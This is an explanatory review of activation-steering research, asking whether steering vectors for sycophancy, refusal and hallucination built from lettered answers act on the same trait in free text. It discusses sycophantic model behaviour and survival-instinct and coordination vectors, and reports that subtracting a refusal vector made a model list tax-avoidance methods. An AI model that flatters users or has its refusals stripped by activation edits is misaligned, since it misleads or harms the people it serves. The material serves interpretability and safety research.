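# Does a steering vector that works in one response format act on the same trait in another?

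## Steering vectors, response formats and constructs

Representation steering methods change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. They usually do this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers extract from the model and add to its activations while it answers. Researchers have built such vectors for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), refusal, personality traits, appetite for risk and much else. They often build and test a vector in a single response format, the form in which the model must answer, such as a choice between lettered options, a rating, free text or a move in a game. If the vector passes the test, they name it after the trait, but whether that name is accurate depends in good part on how the vector acts in other formats.

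### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product, which Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write in terms of π, the model's estimate for the next token:

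P(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In a multiple-choice test, only the probability of the answer letter matters. A page of free text has hundreds of tokens, and the probability of each depends on the tokens before it, so a steering vector's small effect at each step can accumulate or cancel out.

Between the prompt and the probabilities lie the layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, the model behind much of the early steering work, has 32 of them. At each token position it keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own result to it:

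h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward part works only on its own position. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). It then converts the resulting scores, called logits, into next-token probabilities. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so anything a researcher adds at layer 13 is still part of the sum at layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it.

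The unembedding matrix has a row for the token "A" and a row for the token "B". In a lettered test, a steering vector that aligns with the B row minus the A row raises the logit of "B" relative to "A" on any question, whatever B stands for.

### Building the vector and adding it

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took two-option questions, for instance one that asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. They ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour appended and once with the other letter, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The steering vector is the mean difference over N such pairs:

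v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. Using hundreds of pairs tends to average out the peculiarities of any one question.

There is also a mathematical case for the mean difference. Im and Li asked which constant vector v, added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners, as measured by the expected squared distance E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = E(h⁺ − h⁻), the mean difference. This theorem is about activations on one set of pairs. It shows that the mean difference is the best constant summary of everything that separates the two halves of that set, which in lettered pairs includes the letter. In Panickssery and colleagues' plots, activations always split by letter ("letter clustering"), and from about a third of the way up the network they also split by behaviour ("behavioral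 clustering").

Counterbalancing the answer letters should reduce their effect on the steering vector. Suppose, as a simplification, that each pair's difference is t + b when the trait answer is B and t − b when it is A, where t is the trait part and b is the letter part. If a share p of the pairs has the trait answer at B, the mean difference is t + (2p − 1)b. The letter part cancels at p = 0.5, but a fifth of it remains at p = 0.6 and all of it at p = 1.

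To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

The multiplier α, or dose, sets how strongly the vector is applied, and a negative α reverses its direction. Doses are hard to compare across papers because the typical size of the residual stream differs between layers and models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) instead scale each direction by how much the model's activations ordinarily vary along it.

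The recipe doesn't specify where to read the vector or where to add it. Panickssery and colleagues read it at the answer letter and added it at every position after the prompt. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, both read and added it at the position just before the answer. The model hasn't produced a letter at that point but is about to, so the vector can still contain information about the letter. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly read it at the last token of the prompt and injected it into a band of middle layers.

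These choices can change whether a vector works. A vector added only just before the answer acts directly on the first token and only indirectly on the rest. That is enough for a test answered with a single letter, but may be too little for a paragraph. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that its vectors steered reliably when computed from the average over the prompt, but not when computed from the prompt's last token. The best layer for detecting a concept may also differ from the best layer for steering it. In one of the models in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the two were seven layers apart.

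### Scoring the effect

For lettered options the simplest score is the probability of the letter that matches the behaviour. Many studies prefer a margin, the log-likelihood of the target answer minus that of the opposed one. Gao and colleagues, whose answers may run to several tokens, average over the K tokens of each:

s(y) = (1/K) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

m = s(target) − s(opposed)

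The effect of steering is the change in the margin m. Suppose the unsteered model gives the sycophantic option a probability of 0.20 and the other option 0.60, so the margin is ln(0.20/0.60), or −1.10. If steering moves the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.45, the margin rises by 0.85 to −0.25. The model still picks the same answer, so a count of answers would not show this change. The scale of the margin depends on how the answers are written, so Gao and colleagues compare raw margins only when the answers are written the same way.

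Questionnaires yield ratings, typically on a five- or six-point scale from disagreement to agreement. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) gives the model every item twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averages the two ratings. In a behavioural task, the score measures what the model does, such as how many cards it chooses to turn over in a gamble.

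Free text has no answer key, so studies usually have an LLM judge, a second language model, grade each response for the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 grade from 1 to 10. Raj used a later model and a scale from 0 to 4, and hid from the judge which responses came from a steered model. Human checks can partly test how far to trust such grades. Gao and colleagues took the median of three judges and had two people check 180 of the responses, with a third settling disagreements. Raj made no human check and lists this as a limitation.

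### What a score is a score of

Sycophancy is a construct, meaning a disposition that researchers infer from behaviour and cannot observe directly. A score is evidence of that disposition under particular conditions, but other things can produce the same score. A model that picks the flattering option more often after steering may have become more deferential, or it may just have become more likely to choose the letter B or the word "agree". The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, however large the effect or the number of questions, because every question is open to the same alternative explanations.

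Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. They use the term "method variance" for the part of a score that comes from how something is measured rather than from what is measured. Method variance can be large in language models even without steering. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the same questions gave 86.9 per cent correct answers as multiple choice and about 70 per cent as free response. The difference can favour either format. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test on medical cases, 16 of 42 pass-or-fail verdicts changed with the format, ten in favour of free response and six in favour of multiple choice.

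Xu and Sun (2026) argue in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* that a steering vector's name describes how it was built. Their example is a vector for Kantian ethics, built by contrasting an instruction to reason as a Kantian with a neutral instruction. These instructions differ in which ethical framework they request and in whether they request one at all, and the mean difference reflects both differences. Showing that the vector acts on the named construct requires evidence that it changes that trait more than related traits and, for the question here, that it does so when measured by more than one method. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is the classic way to present such evidence.

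### A model with two axes

A toy example shows how badly one format can mislead. Suppose only two directions in the residual stream matter, one for the trait and one for preferring the letter B, and B is always the answer that shows the trait. The lettered test's score has a weight of 0.2 on the trait and 1 on the letter preference. The free-text score has a weight of 1 on the trait and 0 on the letter preference, because free text contains no option letters.

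| Vector (trait, letter B) | Score on letters | Score in free text |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0.82) | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The vectors (1, 1) and (0.1, 1) score similarly on lettered questions, at 1.20 and 1.02, but the first is ten times as strong as the second in free text. The vector (1, 0), which is pure trait, scores lowest on lettered questions, so anyone using those scores to choose between recipes would reject it. The same problem can affect the choice of layer. Panickssery and colleagues and Raj both chose layers by the size of the effect on two-option questions, which is risky to the extent that those questions measure the letter rather than the trait.

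Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general version of the two-axis case. For small doses, the change in the model's output is roughly α × J × v, where α is the dose, v is the steering vector, and J, the Jacobian, lists how much each output changes per unit of each activation. Any part of v that J multiplies to zero has no effect on the output, so infinitely many vectors produce the same result. In the two-axis case, J for the lettered test is the pair of weights (0.2, 1), which sends the vector (1, −0.2) to zero. Adding 0.9 times that vector to (0.1, 1) gives (1, 0.82), which has ten times as much of the trait but still scores 1.02 on the lettered test.

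There is far more room for this in a real model. A margin is a single number, so at any one position on any one question, 4,095 of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions leave it unchanged to a first approximation. Changing formats helps because J depends on the prompt. A new format brings a new J, so parts of the vector that didn't affect the margin before may now affect it.

### Three ways to cross formats

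Papers use the word "generalise" for experiments that differ in what they carry from one format to the other.

A frozen-vector test keeps the vector, its layer and its dose fixed and changes only the response format. Gao and colleagues fix a vector and then reassign the letters to the answers. Raj builds vectors on two-option questions and applies them unchanged to open-ended prompts. Only this design gives evidence about whether a given vector acts on the same trait in both formats.

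A re-extraction test repeats the extraction method in the new format and produces a new vector. Im and Li removed the options from their questions, appended written answers in place of letters, read the activations at the last token and had GPT-4 grade what the model wrote when steered with the new vectors. They conclude that their findings "generalize to open-ended generation". That is a fair claim about the method, but the experiment did not test the vectors extracted from lettered answers. In the two-axis case, the method could return (0.1, 1) from lettered pairs and (1, 0) from prose. Each vector would work in its own format, but the two would be almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1.

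Some experiments reuse only the settings, not the vectors. A researcher finds that layer 13 and a certain coefficient work well with one set of vectors, then uses the same layer and coefficient with different vectors. Raj did this when testing sycophancy across subject matter, building new vectors from questions in one domain and scoring them in another, at a layer and coefficient chosen earlier. The domain changed, but the format did not. Im and Li's open-ended experiment also used the layer from their lettered-answer experiment. Reusing settings successfully can save a tedious search over layers, but it supports only a claim about where in the network to intervene.

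### Why an effect may fail to carry over

A frozen vector can work on letter answers but do nothing in free text for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply. The most obvious is that the vector never represented the trait.

The vector may consist mostly of format features, like (0.1, 1) in the table. In that case, the trait direction exists and steering along it would affect free text, but the recipe did not isolate it. Better pairs would fix this.

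Better pairs would not help if the model represents the trait differently in each format. For example, a third axis, "trait in prose", might alone drive free text, while the original trait axis drives only the choice of options. Kocielnik and colleagues raise this possibility to explain the gap between what models report about themselves on questionnaires and what they do in tasks. It should not be assumed by default, because the same components carry some information in both formats. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the attention heads that carried a user's opinion in lettered questions also carried it in free-form ones. However, information about what the user said is different from a disposition to give in to it.

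Alternatively, the formats may share one representation but read it out differently. In the two-axis case, the trait's weight would drop from 1 to 0.05 in free text. The vector would still change the trait inside the model, but the change would have little effect on the output. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, make the same distinction for unsteered models that judge medical cases differently when they answer with a letter than when they answer in prose. Their "representation-shift" hypothesis is that the model represents the case differently, and their "output-mapping" hypothesis is that it turns the representation into an answer differently. Their measurements favour output mapping but don't exclude a representation shift. The two are hard to tell apart from outputs alone, since either could explain a free-text score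 that barely changes.

A vector may also seem not to transfer because the second measure misses its effect. A model that already refuses nearly everything cannot show an increase in refusal, and a judge with five grades may give the same one before and after a real but modest shift. Forced choices can also hide small shifts. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, the answers moved in steps as the dose rose, at unevenly spaced thresholds, so a dose just short of a threshold would appear to have no effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the size of a transferred effect correlated strongly with how well the test setting responded to its own vector (0.87 and 0.97) and only weakly with how well the transferred vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). A weak result in a setting where no vector works is therefore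 poor evidence against any particular one.

Kocielnik and colleagues also mention the worry that a questionnaire and a task may never have put the model in comparable internal states. Applying the same vector at the same dose in both partly addresses this because it equalises the intervention, but the internal states it acts on may still differ.

A steering vector may work in two response formats only because they share a cue. One of the instructions that Kocielnik and colleagues used to build a risk-taking vector reads, in part, "Flip as many cards as possible". A vector made from it could encode a preference for large quantities. Both a card game that counts cards turned and a questionnaire on which higher numbers mean more risk would score that preference as risk-taking. The two scores would then rise together, which would look like the evidence of a common disposition that a change of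 format is meant to provide.

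## From lettered answers to free text: sycophancy, refusal and hallucination

In the 2023 paper that introduced contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues built steering vectors from activations at the answer letters of lettered questions, added them while Llama 2 answered open questions, and reported that the effects carried over. Two 2026 papers retested that claim with frozen vectors and blinded or multiple judges. (Both cite Panickssery and colleagues as Rimsky et al., the first author's surname on the 2024 conference version.) All three papers cover sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (here, inventing facts or accepting a false premise), and the vectors worked better on some of these traits than on others.

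### The original experiment

Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours. They took their lettered sycophancy questions from existing sets about politics and about research on natural language processing, and used GPT-4 to write the refusal and hallucination questions. They made most of their open questions by deleting the options from held-out lettered questions, but wrote new ones by hand for sycophancy. In one of these, the user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at a dose of 2, Llama 2 7B called this a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it objected that desserts are high in sugar, calories and fat.

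GPT-4 then graded answers to 50 open prompts per behaviour. These are the averages for the 7B model, steered at layer 13:

| Behaviour | Subtracted (−1) | Unsteered | Added (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
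| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

At these doses, adding the vector raised the behaviour and subtracting it lowered the behaviour in five of the seven categories, although the paper reports this for all seven. Refusal did not change, and coordination rose whether the vector was added or subtracted. The paper describes GPT-4's rating scale as running from 1 to 10, but several averages are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given zeros.

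The vector's effect on free-text sycophancy was small in absolute terms, but fine-tuning on the same lettered questions did not reproduce it. When Panickssery and colleagues retrained the 7B model to pick the sycophantic letter, its free-text sycophancy score fell from 0.58 to 0.00, whereas the vector had roughly doubled the original score. Fine-tuning did carry over to free text for other behaviours (it raised corrigibility from 2.82 to 6.49), so the sycophancy result does not reflect a general failure to transfer between formats. Evidently the lettered sycophancy questions contain something that affects prose, and averaging activations captured it while training on the letters did not.

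Panickssery and colleagues also kept the multipliers small for free text, because both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger ones made the writing worse. A lettered test is less demanding because the model only has to produce one sensible token.

### Two re-tests from 2026

Gao and colleagues reproduced the published vectors for the three behaviours in Llama 2 7B and 13B and applied them to the published open prompts. They generated one answer of up to 100 tokens per prompt at each dose (−2, 0 and +2). That gave 918 answers, which GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded from 0 to 10.

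Averaged over the two models, the vectors raised hallucination in free text by 1.60 points (95 per cent interval 0.84 to 2.44) and sycophancy by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75). Refusal changed by −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18), which is compatible with no change. On the lettered questions, a dose of +1 raised the margin by about 3.3 for both hallucination and refusal, enough to multiply the odds of a one-token answer by 27, but lowered it by 0.48 for sycophancy. Choosing vectors by their lettered scores would therefore have meant keeping the refusal vector and discarding the sycophancy vector.

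The results for each model are less tidy:

| Behaviour | Model | Letters: change in margin | Free text: change in grade (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
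| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

The rise in hallucination comes almost entirely from the larger model and the rise in sycophancy mostly from the smaller one. Only one of the six rows, hallucination in the 13B model, shows a clear increase in both formats. (The two hallucination figures average 1.51 rather than the reported 1.60, a discrepancy too small to change the verdict.)

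Raj tested free text as part of a study of how far one can steer a model before damaging it. The study used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, and separately for adding and subtracting, Raj chose the dose that moved the lettered score furthest without lowering the model's scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks by more than a fixed limit. The free-text test used the settings chosen with a limit of three percentage points. On held-out lettered questions, 48 of the 55 settings with a nonzero dose had an effect in the intended direction with an interval that excluded zero.

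Raj gave each model 24 open prompts per behaviour and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the answers from 0 to 4. The averages over the four models were:

| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

It helps to split each row into two parts. Write S₊, S₀ and S₋ for the scores with the vector added, absent and subtracted:

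directional part = (S₊ − S₋) / 2

common part = (S₊ + S₋) / 2 − S₀

If a vector acts on a trait, reversing the vector should reverse the effect, so most of the change should be directional. The common part is the change that stays the same when the sign is reversed. For small doses, the linear approximation α × J × v predicts only a directional part, because it changes sign with α. A common part appears when the dose is large enough for squared terms to matter, when the score hits a ceiling or floor, or when any push of that size disturbs the model.

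Raj's scores give a directional part of 0.71 and a common part of −0.23 for sycophancy, 0.13 and −0.24 for refusal, and 0.00 and +0.22 for hallucination. The split is approximate because Raj chose the doses for adding and subtracting the vector separately, and they may differ. But unequal doses alone would not make hallucination rise both when the vector is added and when it is subtracted.

### Sycophancy

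In all three papers, adding the vector raised the free-text sycophancy score, by 0.68 points in the original experiment, 1.11 in Gao and colleagues' and 0.48 on Raj's shorter scale. These increases are about 7, 11 and 12 per cent of their respective scales. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the rubrics differ, but they don't suggest that the effect depends on one judge or one set of prompts.

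The lettered result needs explaining, because the vector came from lettered questions yet barely raised sycophancy on them. Panickssery and colleagues had already seen this in the 13B model, where adding the vector changed the probability of the sycophantic letter from 0.63 to 0.60. Raj found the same pattern in a separate test, in which he built sycophancy vectors from one subject area at a time and scored them on lettered questions from that area. Adding a vector never raised the score by more than three percentage points in any of the four models, while subtracting it moved the score by up to 26.

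One possible reason comes from Im and Li, who looked only at lettered questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. Adding the mean-difference vector made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours they tested, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector is the shift that turns a typical negative example into a positive one, and nothing ensures that it leaves already positive examples unchanged. If a model leans towards the sycophantic option on most questions, losses on those questions could cancel out gains on the rest. Im and Li didn't test sycophancy, so this is a conjecture.

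A second complication is that the original open questions differ from the lettered ones in subject as well as format. Panickssery and colleagues wrote them by hand to cover a broader range of sycophancy, replacing users' political views with topics like the all-dessert diet. Gao and colleagues reused those prompts, so in both papers the change of subject may explain part of the difference between lettered and free-text results. Raj's prompts stay with politics and language-processing research, the two areas the vectors came from, so they test the effect of format more cleanly. The ordering held there too, with a much larger shift on the research prompts than on the political ones.

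### Refusal

None of the three papers found that adding the refusal vector made models refuse more in free text, although it had a large effect on lettered questions. Several explanations for this difference can be checked against the data.

A preference for one answer letter is not the cause. Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B between the two answers, among other relabellings, and the lettered effects for refusal and hallucination stayed between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original size. They also doubled the dose for the free-text test, so it was not too weak by the standard of the lettered test.

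Some evidence also links the vector to refusal in prose. Panickssery and colleagues compared it with Llama 2's activations at each word of a written answer. The activations pointed along the vector at phrases such as "I cannot help" and the opposite way at a description of the harmful act. They illustrate this with examples rather than a systematic count. Raj found that subtracting the vector did reduce refusal, from 2.62 to 2.25.

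The remaining possible explanations are the prompts and the scoring. Steering cannot increase refusal on requests the model already refuses, and an ordinary request may need very strong steering before any model refuses it. If a test set consists largely of these two kinds of request, its average score will be near the middle of the scale but hardly change. A result in Gao and colleagues' appendix is consistent with this. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the estimated refusal effect was 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which means that practically every prompt received the same grade with and without steering. The other two judges' grades showed slight decreases.

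Im and Li's experiment supports the same conclusion. They built a new refusal vector from written answers instead of letters, so it did not have to transfer between formats. GPT-4's grades still differed by only 0.4 points between adding the vector and subtracting it. On lettered questions, their letter-built vector had moved the probability of the refusing answer between 23 and 88 per cent. Since even a vector built from written answers has so little effect in free text, the letter-built vector's failure there is weak evidence about what it represents. However, Im and Li tuned the multipliers for the lettered test, using values up to 3, and kept them at 1 in free text.

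### New vectors from written answers

Im and Li's open-ended experiment is a re-extraction test, so it can show only whether a recipe works in both formats. Two of the several recipes they compared did well. One was the mean difference. The other, which follows an earlier method called Inference-Time Intervention, trains a classifier to separate positive from negative activations and uses its weights as the vector. The mean difference performed best for all seven behaviours on lettered questions and for four of them in free text.

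| Behaviour | Letters: mean difference | Letters: classifier | Free text: mean difference | Free text: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 79.5% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The lettered columns show the average probability of the target answer with the vector added. The free-text columns show the difference in GPT-4's grade between adding the vector and subtracting it.

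For corrigibility, the classifier's vector moved scores across most of the grading scale, more than three times as far as the mean difference did. Im and Li correctly emphasise that the mean difference came first or second throughout, which supports using it on free text as well as on lettered answers. But a researcher who chose a recipe from the lettered results would have chosen the weaker one for three of the seven behaviours. Some of this may again be due to steering strength. Each recipe had its own tuned multiplier in the lettered test, but all of them ran at plus and minus 1 in free text, so a recipe that produced longer vectors would have had an advantage.

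### Hallucination

Gao and colleagues found a large rise in hallucination when they added the vector. Raj found equally small rises whether he added or subtracted it, and concluded that directional ordering had broken down. The original experiment's results (2.60, 3.28 and 3.84) look directional.

Part of the conflict disappears when similar models are compared. Llama 2 7B is the only model that both 2026 papers steered in free text, and in it Gao and colleagues found a rise of only 0.29, with an interval that includes zero. Nearly all of their effect came from the 13B model, which Raj didn't test. For adding the vector to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the three papers report small and fairly similar effects: 0.56 points in the original, 0.29 in Gao and colleagues' and 0.22 on Raj's 0-to-4 scale. The original's figure is well inside Gao and colleagues' interval.

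The remaining disagreement is over subtracting the vector, which lowered hallucination by 0.68 in the original experiment but raised it by 0.22 in Raj's. Gao and colleagues tabulate only one free-text effect for each model and behaviour, so their results don't resolve it. Raj's figure is an average over four models, so the vector may have worked as intended in one or two of them, but his results for individual models pool all three behaviours and can't show whether it did. The rise is also modest. With 24 prompts, a one-point rise on five of them in every model would give an average of about 0.22.

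Raj's doses never exceeded 2, the dose that Gao and colleagues used, and some were lower because of the limit on capability loss. A weak dose would explain a weak effect, but not an effect with the wrong sign.

The way Raj selected his doses may matter more. The three benchmarks that limited the doses were all multiple-choice, as were the behavioural questions that the doses had to move, so nothing in the procedure protected the model's ability to write. When Raj later checked the same settings on tasks he had not used for selection, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that the model must work through in writing, had dropped by 10 percentage points on average. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen by 6.6 per cent, and it rose more at larger doses. The drop in accuracy is uncertain for any single setting, since only 14 of 56 had intervals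 that excluded zero. Still, a model that makes more mistakes in arithmetic may also make more mistakes of fact, whichever way the vector points. That would produce the common part of Raj's scores.

A random-direction control in free text could test this explanation. If random vectors of the same length also raised hallucination by about 0.2, the effect would not be specific to the hallucination vector. Raj ran three sets of control vectors, but only on lettered questions. One set was matched for how much it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The controls barely changed the score, while the real vectors raised it by 12 percentage points on average. Gao and colleagues report no random controls for their free-text prompts either.

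Raj's paper contains good evidence that the change in format, and not merely unfamiliar content, caused the vectors to lose their direction. He applied the same frozen hallucination settings to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, presented with two options each. Although the questions were new to the vectors, seven of the eight combinations of model and direction moved the right way, by between 3.5 and 9.2 percentage points. The vectors therefore kept their direction on new content with two options, but lost it, at least on average, when the options were removed.

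The 2026 papers also differ in answer length, and neither tests its effect. Gao and colleagues stopped every answer at 100 tokens, a short paragraph. Raj allowed 2,056 tokens, and 4,096 on a second attempt. A longer answer has more room for false statements and gives steering more time to push the text off course.

### How judges can mislead

Steered text is hard to grade. Gao and colleagues' rubric for hallucination runs from 0, an accurate correction, to 10, a confident fabrication or the endorsement of a false premise. An answer that repeats itself or becomes incoherent halfway through fits neither description, but the judge must still give it a score. If the judge treats incoherence as fabrication, any vector strong enough to damage the writing will appear to cause hallucination. The same answer might lower a refusal score because it contains no recognisable refusal.

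This could plausibly explain Raj's hallucination scores, but none of the papers measured how often it happens. It differs from the general-damage explanation, in which the additional falsehoods are real and the judge correctly counts them, even though the vector has not changed any disposition to make things up. Grading coherence separately would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Raj did remove the worst cases, twelve answers from Llama 3.1 that were still running at 4,096 tokens. Seven had the refusal vector subtracted and five had the hallucination vector added. He also discarded the other two answers to each of those prompts, so that every comparison stayed complete. This kept endless text out of the grading, but it also removed prompts on which steering had its most dramatic effect. The effect on the hallucination results is small, because only five of 96 prompts are missing.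 If all five answers had received the maximum grade of 4, the average with the vector added would have risen from 2.08 to about 2.18. The omission is a bigger problem for refusal, because subtraction was the one direction that seemed to work, and it left Llama 3.1 unable to finish on 7 of its 24 prompts. Gao and colleagues could not have seen this failure, because they limited answers to 100 tokens.

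Checks against human graders help, though less than the headline correlations imply. Gao and colleagues' judges correlated with people at 0.927 over 180 answers, but those answers include outright refusals and full compliance, flat corrections and confident inventions, which are easy to tell apart. A steering effect is the difference between two answers to one prompt, and it is usually much smaller. Gao and colleagues also computed the 12 steering effects available in the same sample. The correlation for these was 0.887, and judges and people disagreed on the direction of two. Some disagreement was likely because each effect rests on only ten prompts, but the human check still supports the rise of 2.72 in the 13B model far better than it supports any interpretation of the −0.13.

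Judges also use scales differently. Claude gave every grade from 0 to 10, while Gemini favoured the values that the rubric described. A judge like Gemini may turn a gradual change into a jump when an answer crosses from one description to the next. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's grades could also depend on the wording of the grading prompt. They compared a sample of the grades with their own and found that they agreed well, but they give no figure.

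Some answers would be hard for anyone to grade. Raj prints Llama 3.1's response, with the refusal vector subtracted, to a question about how to avoid paying taxes. The model first says that it can't provide information on that, then lists deductions, tax-efficient investments and retirement accounts. A judge would record a refusal and no effect of steering if it gave most weight to the opening, but compliance and a large effect if it gave most weight to the list.

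## Whether a vector moves the meaning or the answer label

Researchers can answer part of the question without grading any prose by keeping the lettered format and changing which answer each letter stands for. A vector that acts on the trait should then favour whichever letter now stands for the answer showing the trait, while one that acts on the letter B will keep favouring B.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of two-option questions in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They steered each question at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, measured the logit of the trait answer minus the logit of the other answer, and fitted a line to that difference against steering strength. They call the line's slope "steerability". A vector that controls a trait should give a positive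 slope on nearly every question, but the slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half were negative.

Part of the variation depended on how the answer was labelled. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the trait, and which of "Yes" and "No" did where those were the options, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. The average slope still differed depending on whether the trait answer was A or B. Steering worked better when the trait answer was B on questions about accepting a change to a neutral goal, and when it was A on questions about the model's awareness of being a language model. Tan and colleagues call this "steerability bias". It differs from an ordinary preference for one letter, because a model can choose A too often and still be equally easy to steer towards either letter.

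An average over a balanced test set can hide such a bias completely. Suppose steering pushes the model by s towards the trait and by c towards the letter B. The slope is s + c on questions where B shows the trait and s − c on the others, so the average is s however large c is. If c is larger than s, steering moves the model away from the trait on half of the questions, but the average is still positive. Balancing the letters during extraction should have removed c if the letter contributes the same amount to every pair's activations. The bias remained, which suggests that the letter's contribution varies between pairs, or that the model responds differently to the same vector when the letters are swapped.

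The bias that Tan and colleagues measured explains much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. They tested only multiple-choice questions because earlier work had reported that multiple-choice and open-ended results usually agree.

### Moving the labels under a fixed vector

Gao and colleagues asked a steered model the same question several times, moving the answer labels each time. Their main data come from NormBank, a collection of judgements about what is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The items come in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected for the chef.

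To build a vector from taboo to expected, they gave the model the taboo and expected versions of each scenario, with the answers always labelled A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the residual stream just before the answer, subtracted the taboo activations from the expected ones, and averaged the differences over up to 2,048 pairs. They built vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected in the same way. The model should be about to write C after the chef's scenario and A after the engineer's, so the mean difference can contain both the change in meaning from taboo to expected and the change in label from A to C.

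They then froze the vector, its layer (about three quarters of the way up the network), its position and its dose, and relabelled the options on new questions. Write Δs(o) for the change that steering makes in the log-likelihood of answer o. Call the label that the vector should favour the target, and the label that it should move away from the source. Two quantities now compete:

semantic-label effect = Δs(letter that now means the target) − Δs(letter that now means the source)

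extraction-index effect = Δs(letter that meant the target at extraction) − Δs(letter that meant the source at extraction)

To test the vector from taboo to expected, one can relabel the options so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. If the vector acts on meaning, it should raise A relative to B, making the semantic-label effect, Δs(A) − Δs(B), positive. The extraction-index effect, Δs(C) − Δs(A), will be positive if the vector acts on letters, which here means pushing the model away from "expected".

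Under that relabelling, the old letters gained 3.00 and the meaning moved by −0.33. These are averages over the three vectors and four models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B), after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. A gain of 3.00 multiplies the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by 20, while the odds of the correct target against the correct source fall by about 28 per cent. The other mappings gave the following results:

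| What A / B / C now mean | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

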